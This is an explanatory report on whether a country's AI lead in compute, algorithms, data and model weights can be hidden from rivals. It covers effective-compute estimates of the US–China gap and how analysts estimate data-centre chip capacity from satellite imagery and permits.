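# Which parts of a national AI lead can be kept secret: compute, algorithms, data and model weights

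## What there is to hide, and from whom

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They write text and software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks on their own. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and officials in both countries regard being ahead as a matter of national security. The national lead is the time, usually given by analysts in months, by which one country's best AI systems are ahead of its nearest rival's.

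A government with a lead in AI might want to hide it, and its rival will want to know how large the lead is. The lead depends on warehouses full of chips, ideas known to some thousands of people, collections of data, and finished models. Hiding each of these is a very different problem, so both sides need to consider them separately.

### How a frontier model comes about

Ben Buchanan's 2020 paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* summarizes modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computer scientists had long divided their subject into these three inputs. Buchanan, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), presented the division to policymakers as the "AI triad", and people who write about AI and security still start from it.

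His worked example was GPT-3, a text generator from the American company OpenAI. The engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of human writing. They designed a network with around 175 billion adjustable numbers to predict which word comes next. Then they trained it for days on high-performance computers, adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions.

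Those adjustable numbers are the weights. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing nodes, and each weight is the strength of one connection between two nodes. When the network makes a wrong prediction, the training algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the same mistake a little less likely. Over billions or trillions of examples, these small changes produce a working model. The finished model is a file of these weights.

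The recipe has since grown longer and far more expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the first stage of training and the one that uses the most computing power, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model using example answers or an algorithm that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check whether an answer is right, so developers can set the model practice tasks and reward correct solutions. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

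The chips are still needed after training, because every answer a model gives takes computation. Newer "reasoning" models take more because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to the same report, recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from this extra computation at the time of use, and less from sheer size.

### Four components and their physical form

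Buchanan's three components are all inputs to a model. For questions of secrecy, the weights that training produces should count as a fourth. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls them the end product of the whole investment, since a thief who has them can reproduce the model's capabilities and bypass the research behind it.

Compute is the specialised chips, together with the buildings and the power that run them. It is heavy, hot and fixed in place. Chips differ a good deal in speed, so a bare count of them says little, and analysts convert to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research organisation that tracks the industry, computes it like this:

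H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit also allows comparison between countries. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips amount to about 460,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly three quarters of an H100 each. Epoch AI warns that these figures reflect specifications on paper and that real performance can differ.

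*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research institute RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some fit into a few sentences, while others are training pipelines of tens of thousands of lines of code. The same insight often exists in several forms at once. A training recipe, for example, can be stored as code on a server, described in a document in a shared folder and remembered by the people who worked it out.

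This report counts people with the algorithms, not as a fifth component, because a researcher who changes employer takes along much of what the old employer knew, including things nobody wrote down. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claims in his essay *Situational Awareness* that many key algorithmic secrets would fit into a short conversation. He was campaigning for much stricter security, but participants in the RAND workshop made a similar point. They said the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most current models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development.

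Training data is the text, code, expert answers and practice tasks from which a model learns. It consists of a great many files, and the workers who clean, label and write it have handled a good part of it. The definition of algorithmic insight that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use includes a new method for cleaning data at scale, but the cleaned dataset itself is data.

A model's weights are numbers stored in one large file. At two bytes per number, GPT-3's 175 billion weights would take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Developers now mostly keep the size of their models secret, but the weights are still a large file of numbers.

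### Detection and acquisition

Calling a component "concealable" mixes two questions. One is whether a rival can detect it, that is, learn that it exists and roughly how large or how good it is. The other is whether a rival can acquire it by theft, leak or copying. A rival may be able to do one but not the other.

Amazon built a data centre for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. You et al. used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that it had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by January 2026. A foreign government with the same data would know a great deal about Anthropic's computing capacity, but to match the site it would still have to find the chips, power and money itself.

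Satellites can't detect a file of model weights, and a developer can finish a model and use it only inside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know particularly little about systems in internal use. But an intruder who reaches the server can copy the whole file. The copy works exactly as well as the original, which stays in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

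Algorithmic insights fall on both sides of this divide, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list "observability" among their security characteristics, meaning whether outsiders can infer an insight from how a system behaves. Reasoning models were easy to notice and reverse-engineer, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace. A rival who learns only that something works may also figure out how to do it independently, which ends an advantage as surely as theft does.

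Detection can also be partial, since an observer may know that a building holds AI chips without knowing whose work they do. Epoch AI estimates separately who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents the estimates of use, which cover research, training and running finished models.

| Component | Physical form | What detection would reveal | What acquisition would involve |
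|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Buildings, chips, power supply | Where the sites are, how many chips they hold, who uses them | Buying, renting, smuggling or seizing chips |
| Algorithmic insight | Heads, code, documents | That a technique exists and roughly what it does | Taking code or notes, or recruiting someone who knows |
| Training data | Many files | What kinds of material a developer uses, and how much | Copying the files |
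| Model weights | One large file | That a model exists and how capable it is | Copying the file |

Which column matters more depends on what the government fears. A government that expects its rival to respond with a crash programme or sabotage has to avoid detection. In the extreme case, it would want a covert project, an AI development effort that other states don't know exists. A government that only wants to stay ahead can tolerate being watched, as long as nobody gets a copy.

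The value of a copy also depends on what is copied. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights provide a capability that is ready to use, whereas a stolen insight lets the thief keep building better models, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to act on it. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's preferences between answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication would have built better models from then on, but would not have gained a model they could run immediately.

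### Who is looking

Three kinds of observer matter, and they differ in what they can see, what they can take and what they can do with it.

A foreign intelligence service can draw on the widest range of sources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists satellites, intercepted communications, financial records, human sources and tracking where AI researchers work, among other methods of finding a hidden project. Scher suggests that financial intelligence might show chip rentals or hiring. He compares finding a hidden AI project with past searches for covert weapons programmes and thinks AI research is harder to detect, because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. To learn about anything else, a service needs access to people and their communications.

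Much of this literature comes from people who design international agreements, and many of their methods, such as on-site inspectors and cameras in server halls, depend on the other side's consent. Without an agreement, a rival has only the information it can collect on its own.

Intelligence services also steal. In Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*, Western officials describe a Chinese effort that includes hacking, recruiting informants, investing in strategic companies and funding academic research. China has long denied such accusations and says it is a victim of American spying. Attackers vary enormously in capability, so RAND defines five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker.

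An employee can steal secrets without being a professional spy. A court in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer with ties to technology companies in China, after he uploaded 2,000 pages of confidential documents on Google's AI and supercomputing infrastructure to a cloud account.

A rival laboratory has fewer means of collection but understands what it finds far better. Its staff can read a competitor's papers, measure its public models, hire away its researchers and try out a rumoured technique on their own chips. They can also open an account, put questions to the competitor's model and train their own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it transfers part of that model's ability without the laboratory ever obtaining the weight file. Distillation cannot by itself push a model past the best that exists, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*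 notes, because it needs an existing model to learn from.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused China-based AI companies of distilling American frontier models, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026) reports that the alleged motives were to save money and reach the market sooner. This is an allegation by one of the two competing governments, but it at least shows what American officials believe a rival laboratory can do with ordinary access.

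Finally, open-source researchers use only publicly available information. Epoch AI is the main example. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how Epoch AI found candidate data centres in public sources, then confirmed the details from permits, company documents and satellite images. Suppliers are another source of information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a data centre needs many specialised components besides AI chips, and that the firms selling them make public statements and keep records.

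Even simple arithmetic on company accounts can give a rough estimate of how many AI chips a company has sold. The chip designer AMD disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. You et al. put the price of its main AI chip at $10,000 to $15,000. If AMD had sold only that chip, it would have sold between about 330,000 and 500,000 of them. Their actual calculation is more detailed, with several chip types and a price range for each. The results are still rough, and most of the ranges in the Epoch AI database span a factor of about two.

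Researchers of this sort steal nothing and have no secret sources. But they publish their findings, so any intelligence service can build on them, and a competent state will know at least what they can establish from public material.

### The order of work

An analyst judging whether a lead can be hidden should first find out what it consists of, because there is little point in guarding a component that contributes almost nothing. The next step is to ask, for each component, whether a particular observer could detect it and whether that observer could acquire it. The choice of observer matters because a file that is safe from a rival company may not be safe from a state. The analyst should combine the answers last, because the components depend on one another. Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them on, and an observer who knows how many chips a country has can estimate how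 large a model it could train.

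## Working out what the lead consists of

Chips, ideas and data come in different units, so nobody can simply add up a country's advantages. Analysts get around this by converting everything into compute. Suppose a better technique lets a developer train the same model with half the computing. The developer can bank the saving, or can spend the full budget and get a model that would previously have needed twice as much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute on this basis:

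effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency gained from better algorithms and data

Model weights are not a separate term in the calculation because training produces them from the other inputs. The country with more effective compute therefore normally has better weights too, until someone copies them.

### From a ratio to a number of months

If effective compute at the frontier grows by the same factor every year, a ratio between two countries corresponds to a length of time. It is the time the follower needs, at that rate of growth, to reach the point where the leader is today:

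lead in years = ln(ratio of effective compute) / ln(yearly growth factor)

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used the same division to convert the transformer's efficiency gain into years of progress. They estimated that the transformer made training about seven times more efficient, over nine years in which all algorithmic gains multiplied efficiency by about 20,000. Since ln(7) / ln(20,000) is about 20%, where ln is the natural logarithm, the transformer accounted for about a fifth of the nine years' progress, or nearly two years.

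In this illustrative example, physical compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. The leading country has five times its rival's compute and is 1.5 times as efficient, which gives it 7.5 times as much effective compute. Its lead is therefore ln(7.5) / ln(15) = 0.74 years, or 8.9 months. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the lead can be split into 7.1 months from compute and 1.8 months from efficiency.

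The length of the lead depends on the growth rate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, puts the historical growth of effective compute at roughly 10x a year. At that rate, the same 7.5x advantage would amount to a lead of ten and a half months. But compute's share of the lead stays at about 80% whatever the growth rate, because it depends only on the two ratios. An analyst who wants to know what a lead consists of therefore needs good estimates of both ratios, and the efficiency ratio is much harder to estimate.

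### The case for compute

The most direct attempt so far to measure it comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They assembled 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they calculated training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model trains on. Performance is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, corrected for lucky guesses. Then they fitted this regression:

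log-odds of the score = constant + β × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score s are ln(s / (1 − s)), and using them keeps predicted scores between 0% and 100%. The period effect measures progress that all developers share. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is whatever lets one company consistently get more from its compute than others do. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

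The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. The formula 10^(effect/β) converts the other effects into multiples of compute. The effect for the last period is 0.69, which gives 7.5, so a developer in the first period, which ended in autumn 2023, would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of a similar model from the winter of 2024–25.

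Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period with a score of 30.2%, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last with 84.6%. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between the two. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Scale contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7 and the developer +0.3, while GPT-4.5 itself contributed −1.3, meaning it performed worse than its compute would predict.

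Differences between developers matter more below the frontier. In the paper's main estimate, 14–18% of performance differences come from the developer, and the most efficient developer of small models gets up to 61 times as much from its compute as the least efficient. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold. Most surprisingly, efficiency varies widely even among models from the same company. After allowing for size and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much performance from its compute as one at the 10th, so developers evidently don't fully control what makes their own models efficient.

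The paper concludes that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute. That would make a lead harder to hide, because compute is the component that has to be housed in visible buildings.

### What the 80–90% figure leaves out

A national lead is a gap between two rivals at one date, whereas the 80–90% figure breaks down a frontier model's score and the growth of that score over time. If two countries had each increased their compute 5,000-fold over the period, most of each country's progress would have come from compute, but compute would explain none of the gap between them.

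The paper's results for major developers come closer to showing what the lead consists of. Across their 122 models, compute accounts for about 45% of the differences in score. For the larger 61, all the regression's factors together explain 61% of the differences, and the other 39% is specific to individual models. β also drops to 0.47, so extra compute raises scores less. The developer's share of the explanation ranges from 14% to 34%, depending on which models are included.

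Applying the conversion formula to the coefficients for those 61 models roughly suggests that OpenAI gets about four times as much from its compute as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that Google gets about as much as DeepSeek. But the standard error on OpenAI's coefficient alone is larger than the difference between OpenAI's and DeepSeek's coefficients, so the true ratio between the two companies could easily be 1.

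Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning methods, high-quality datasets, engineering skill and "teacher models" among the possible sources of the developer effect, so it isn't a measure of algorithmic secrets either. A company that distilled a rival's model would look efficient by this measure even if it had invented nothing.

The inputs are also uncertain, because companies rarely disclose the size of their closed models and the compute figures for the largest ones are outsiders' estimates. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 operations. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, took xAI's Grok 3 to be the most compute-intensive model up to July 2025, several months after GPT-4.5 came out, and put it at about 4 × 10^26. If they were right, the GPT-4.5 figure is at least ten times too high. With the same β, the contribution of scale would then drop from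 2.9 to 2.1, still most of the 2.5 total. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, which made DeepSeek V3 the top model. Scale remained the largest contributor, but the components in the table for this second analysis don't add up to the total it gives, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

The more serious gap is that the data cover training tokens, mainly from pre-training, and not computation at the time of use. The main analysis therefore left out ten reasoning models. Including them made frontier progress less dependent on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. The data also end in March 2025, before most of the recent shift towards post-training, and are based mainly on one exam. Repeating the analysis with a mathematics test gave a similar ranking of factors, with somewhat larger effects for shared progress and the developer.

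Models that perform about equally well can differ greatly in training compute. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. In early 2025 DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3 and Grok 3 scored 138.7, although Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much training compute. R1 was a reasoning model, which probably explains much of the difference.

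### How fast efficiency improves

A second way to judge the role of algorithms is to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. These estimates vary widely.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of slightly less than 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post that compares such estimates, quotes a guess of about 4x from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues placed models and benchmarks on a single scale and estimated roughly 6x. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16x to 60x for 2023 to 2025.

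These numbers partly measure different things. The 3x figure covers only pre-training, while MIRI's also includes post-training. MIRI also measures "catch-up" progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of capability that already exists. This measure is the relevant one for a follower, but it includes gains from imitation, which don't help a leader.

The methods are also shaky. MIRI draws a line through the most efficient models at each capability level. Epoch AI points out that such lines often rest on a few models and have sometimes implied gains of 30,000x a year. Some statistical models assume that all laboratories have equally good software at any one time, and correcting for that could lower the estimated rate a lot.

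Epoch AI's survey found estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.1x to 300x a year. Its author's best guess is 10x, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, though he says he might give a different number on another day. A simpler estimate, 2x to 5x a year, comes from comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on the same exam.

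Much of this "algorithmic" progress may have come from better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of it did, and that the years 2022 to 2024 were largely spent scaling up models and data. He thinks algorithms have begun to contribute more since then. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by varying model design and training data separately. They compared the design of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with that of a modern open model. They also compared OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with a much larger 2025 collection filtered by a trained classifier. Changing the data made more difference than changing the design, though they say it would be naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. The distinction matters for secrecy because datasets and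 techniques leak in different ways.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that compute and efficiency are not separate factors, although the formula for effective compute treats them as separate.

One study removed the modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same level of error. Most improvements were worth less than 2x. Multiplying the individual gains together predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that came before it, but the measured figure was 7.9 times. At this size, the experiments therefore showed less than 10x of the supposed 22,000x gain since 2012.

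Next they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9x at a loose error threshold to 29x at a stricter one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the trend gives a 352x gain for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data contributes another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and everything else they included contributes a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of the total gain.

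This extends the trend a long way, since the largest networks in the experiments had 29 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic. Gundlach and colleagues didn't experiment with data, and their study stops at 2023, before reasoning models. Still, the result is consistent with other evidence. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* puts the transformer's gain at 10x to 50x at large scale and describes some techniques that brought little benefit, or did harm, in small tests.

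If some algorithmic techniques give large gains only when run with a lot of compute, those secrets are worth less to a country with few chips. A rival could steal such a technique, test it on a modest cluster, see almost no improvement and discard it. A laboratory with a large cluster would also discover more of these techniques.

It would also mean that some of a leader's apparent efficiency comes from its compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain from a technique grows with the fourth root of compute. If two countries use the same technique but one has five times the compute, that country will appear about 1.5 times as efficient, because the fourth root of five is about 1.5. In the worked example above, this effect could account for all 1.8 months of the non-compute lead, even if the leader had no secrets.

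### How far ahead the United States is

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. In data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models is often confused with this one. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. This is a different gap from the one between the countries. Most leading open models are Chinese, but Chinese companies also have closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, and American companies also release open ones. The two averages also cover different periods, so together they don't show that China has closed three months of the gap.

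Official American estimates are slightly larger. An online discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* attributes that finding to a May 2026 evaluation by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. One participant noted that the evaluation relied partly on tests that only the US government can run. That guards against developers who tune their models to public tests, but it also means nobody else can check the result, and the evaluator has an obvious interest in the outcome.

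Other reports suggest a much smaller gap. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% difference in score between the top models, from Stanford University's AI Index. This can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising, and when the best models are all close to full marks, a small difference in score can hide a large one in ability. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, says more cautiously that Chinese laboratories innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute.

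Even with a good index, the lead in months depends on how it is defined, because new models arrive at intervals and rarely have identical scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three options: compare the follower's model with the frontier model just above it, compare it with the one just below, or fit smooth curves to both countries' scores and measure the gap between them. scaling01 prefers the curves. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 in November 2025). It was therefore between five and eight and a half months behind.

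All of these figures compare models that outsiders can test. The economist Noah Smith argues in his newsletter Noahpinion that they understate the American lead. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that its GLM-5.3 had slightly beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, though it was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks. Nobody had independently verified those results. An early version of Mythos came out in April, but according to Smith the original finished training in January, and Anthropic held it back over cybersecurity concerns. Counting from January adds three months to the gap. Anthropic has also said it has better models in-house.

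### Chips owned and chips in one project

The most common mistake in judging a national lead is to treat all of the country's chips as the compute of a single project. The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. Under the illustrative formula, that fivefold advantage corresponds to a lead of 7.1 months.

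No single developer controls 75% of the world's chips. By the same estimate, Google had about 15% and didn't use all of it for AI, OpenAI had 5–10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the group's scenario, China pools 10% of the world's chips in one national project, while the leading American project has 15–20%. The American project's advantage would then be only 1.5x to 2x, which the formula converts to a lead of about two to three months, even though the United States would still own five times as many chips as China. The group can therefore believe both that compute decides the race and that China will be only three to six months behind through 2028.

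Chips spread across separate projects are still a reserve, because they can be combined. Berg and Ho calculate that merging American compute into one project would give the largest project four to five times as much. Based on the trend in compute alone, that would bring scaling forward by about a year. At the illustrative 15x a year, which also includes efficiency gains, the same step is worth six to seven months of capability. An observer therefore has to watch for consolidation as well as new construction, and a government planning a covert project can count only the chips it can bring in secretly.

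### Do algorithmic secrets decide the race?

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argues that stealing American algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a cluster ten or more times larger. He reasons that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3x a year, that leading laboratories no longer publish their advances, and that the old approach of training larger models on more internet text would soon run out of data. In his view, no number of chips could make up for lacking the method that came next. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, with an advantage worth 10x to 100x in compute.

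By the illustrative formula, a 10x advantage in algorithms would be worth 10 months by itself, and a 100x advantage 20 months. A fivefold advantage in compute would bring the total to between 17 and 27 months. Epoch AI has measured an average of seven months. So either the algorithmic advantage is much smaller than Aschenbrenner expected, or efficiency is improving much faster than 3x a year.

Aschenbrenner would explain this by saying that the secrets leaked, and his opponents agree. The AI Futures Project says companies in both countries constantly pick up each other's advances, which keeps them all within about a year of each other. They disagree about whether this can be stopped. Aschenbrenner thinks the secrets can be defended, while the AI Futures Project expects that a severe crackdown would drive researchers away. Data from years when ideas spread easily, including everything Mertens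 and colleagues measured, can't show what would happen if ideas stopped spreading.

The breakdown of the lead depends on the rate of progress. The table converts a measured lead of seven months into a ratio of effective compute, with physical compute growing 5x a year. It then assumes that the leading American developer has five times the compute of its Chinese rival, the low end of the AI Futures Project's comparison of OpenAI with DeepSeek. The rest of the ratio must come from algorithms and data.

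| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute ratio behind a seven-month lead | Advantage left for algorithms and data |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.9x | none |
| 6x | 7.3x | 1.5x |
| 16x | 12.9x | 2.6x |
| 60x | 28x | 5.6x |

Compute explains the whole lead at 3x a year, while algorithms and data together account for slightly more than half of it at 60x. Even then, the advantage is well short of 10x, and the calculation doesn't show how much of it consists of ideas that a government could classify.

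## Testing whether a large data centre can be hidden

Compute is the obvious component to test first because it probably accounts for much of the American lead and needs large buildings. A rival without inspectors on site has to find those buildings and estimate their computing capacity from outside.

### What gives a site away

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the operator must remove continuously to keep the equipment from failing. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s produce about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. That is 5,000 watts per square metre, about five times the intensity of strong midday sunlight. Most modern AI data centres therefore have cooling equipment outside the building or on the roof, where a satellite can photograph it.

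Cooling towers release heat from warm water into the air and have a few large circular fans on top. Air-cooled chillers blow air across a coil of refrigerant, and from above they look like rows of boxes with many small fans. Each box at OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 24 fans.

Fans alone don't identify a data centre, since many other buildings have them. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation compiles its public map of AI data centres, adds two more features to look for. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the building. A substation, where power lines from the grid come in, usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables. In China the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, but the cables still come out of it. Warehouses also have big flat roofs, but they can be told apart by the trucks and loading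 bays around their edges.

Construction is even harder to hide than the finished site. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres, which is too coarse to count fans but sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Before the roof goes on, a sharper image may show where the builders plan to put the rows of computer racks.

Companies building in the United States also have to apply for permits. A data centre normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air, and the paperwork lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Many operators install enough backup power to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity is a useful first estimate of the site's power demand. The largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that, so Epoch AI checks the total capacity against other evidence.

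### From a satellite image to a number of chips

To estimate a site's power, an analyst at Epoch AI first identifies the type of cooling, then counts the units and the fans on each and measures the fans. This takes very sharp images, with each pixel covering 30 centimetres or less. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then gives the amount of heat that one such unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

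IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power used by the computing equipment. The cooling overhead corrects for the heat that the cooling system also removes from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole facility's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence of a different figure.

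One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their combined cooling capacity is 210.5 MW according to the model, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to 211.7 MW by the industry's usual rules. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so with a PUE of 1.2 the computers in this building could use about 175 to 210 MW.

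The next step goes from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)

For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses an overhead factor of 1.74. At that overhead, a site with 100 MW of IT power could run about 57,500 chips that draw 1,000 watts each. If each chip performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, the site holds about 115,000 H100-equivalents.

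A photograph of a data centre doesn't show which chips are inside. Unless the owner has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was acquiring at the time, assuming they take three months to go into service. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists four types of Google chip at that site, for an estimated total of 199,000 H100-equivalents.

A data centre's computing capacity per megawatt depends heavily on the type of chip it uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of IT power and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), has 946 MW and 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Horinger therefore has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Colossus 2 has almost 1,200. Empty racks may explain some of the gap, since Epoch AI assumes that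 only about 76% of the racks at Horinger are in use. But an analyst who assumed Horinger was full of Nvidia chips would still overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half. The difference also makes hiding a site harder for China, because a site with Huawei's chips must remove more heat for the same amount of computing.

### How far to trust the estimates

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has seen smaller errors. In the two cases where it learned the true capacity, the model was almost exactly right, and in other cases the estimates fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value. These results make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had tuned it using the same reference data. Further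 analysis suggests that four out of five estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

At the illustrative growth rate of 15x a year in effective compute, a twofold error in estimating a country's compute would change its estimated lead by about three months, and a 1.4-fold error by a month and a half. Errors at individual sites should partly cancel out in a national total, unless the analysts make the same mistake at every site.

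Misidentifying the equipment can lead to much larger errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1,500 MW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard data centre is a bigger problem. It can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, so a large AI site can lack the most useful signature even when nobody is trying to hide it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

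Epoch AI therefore compares several sources where it can. For the Abilene site, it had six, including reported power figures and its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### Following a site over time

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* checks companies' claims about their sites against satellite images. Its author is a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's map, so it isn't an entirely independent check on Epoch AI's approach.

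One of the two sites in the study is the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced the 100 MW project in October 2024, but an image from May 2024 already shows fenced construction yards on the land. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. A picture taken less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. A foreign government relying on the press releases would have thought the project was months further along than it was.

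The other site is the original Colossus in Memphis. In 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines there, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. The study also compares Epoch AI's estimates of the site's power, which range from about 200 to 500 MW, with a published figure of 300 MW.

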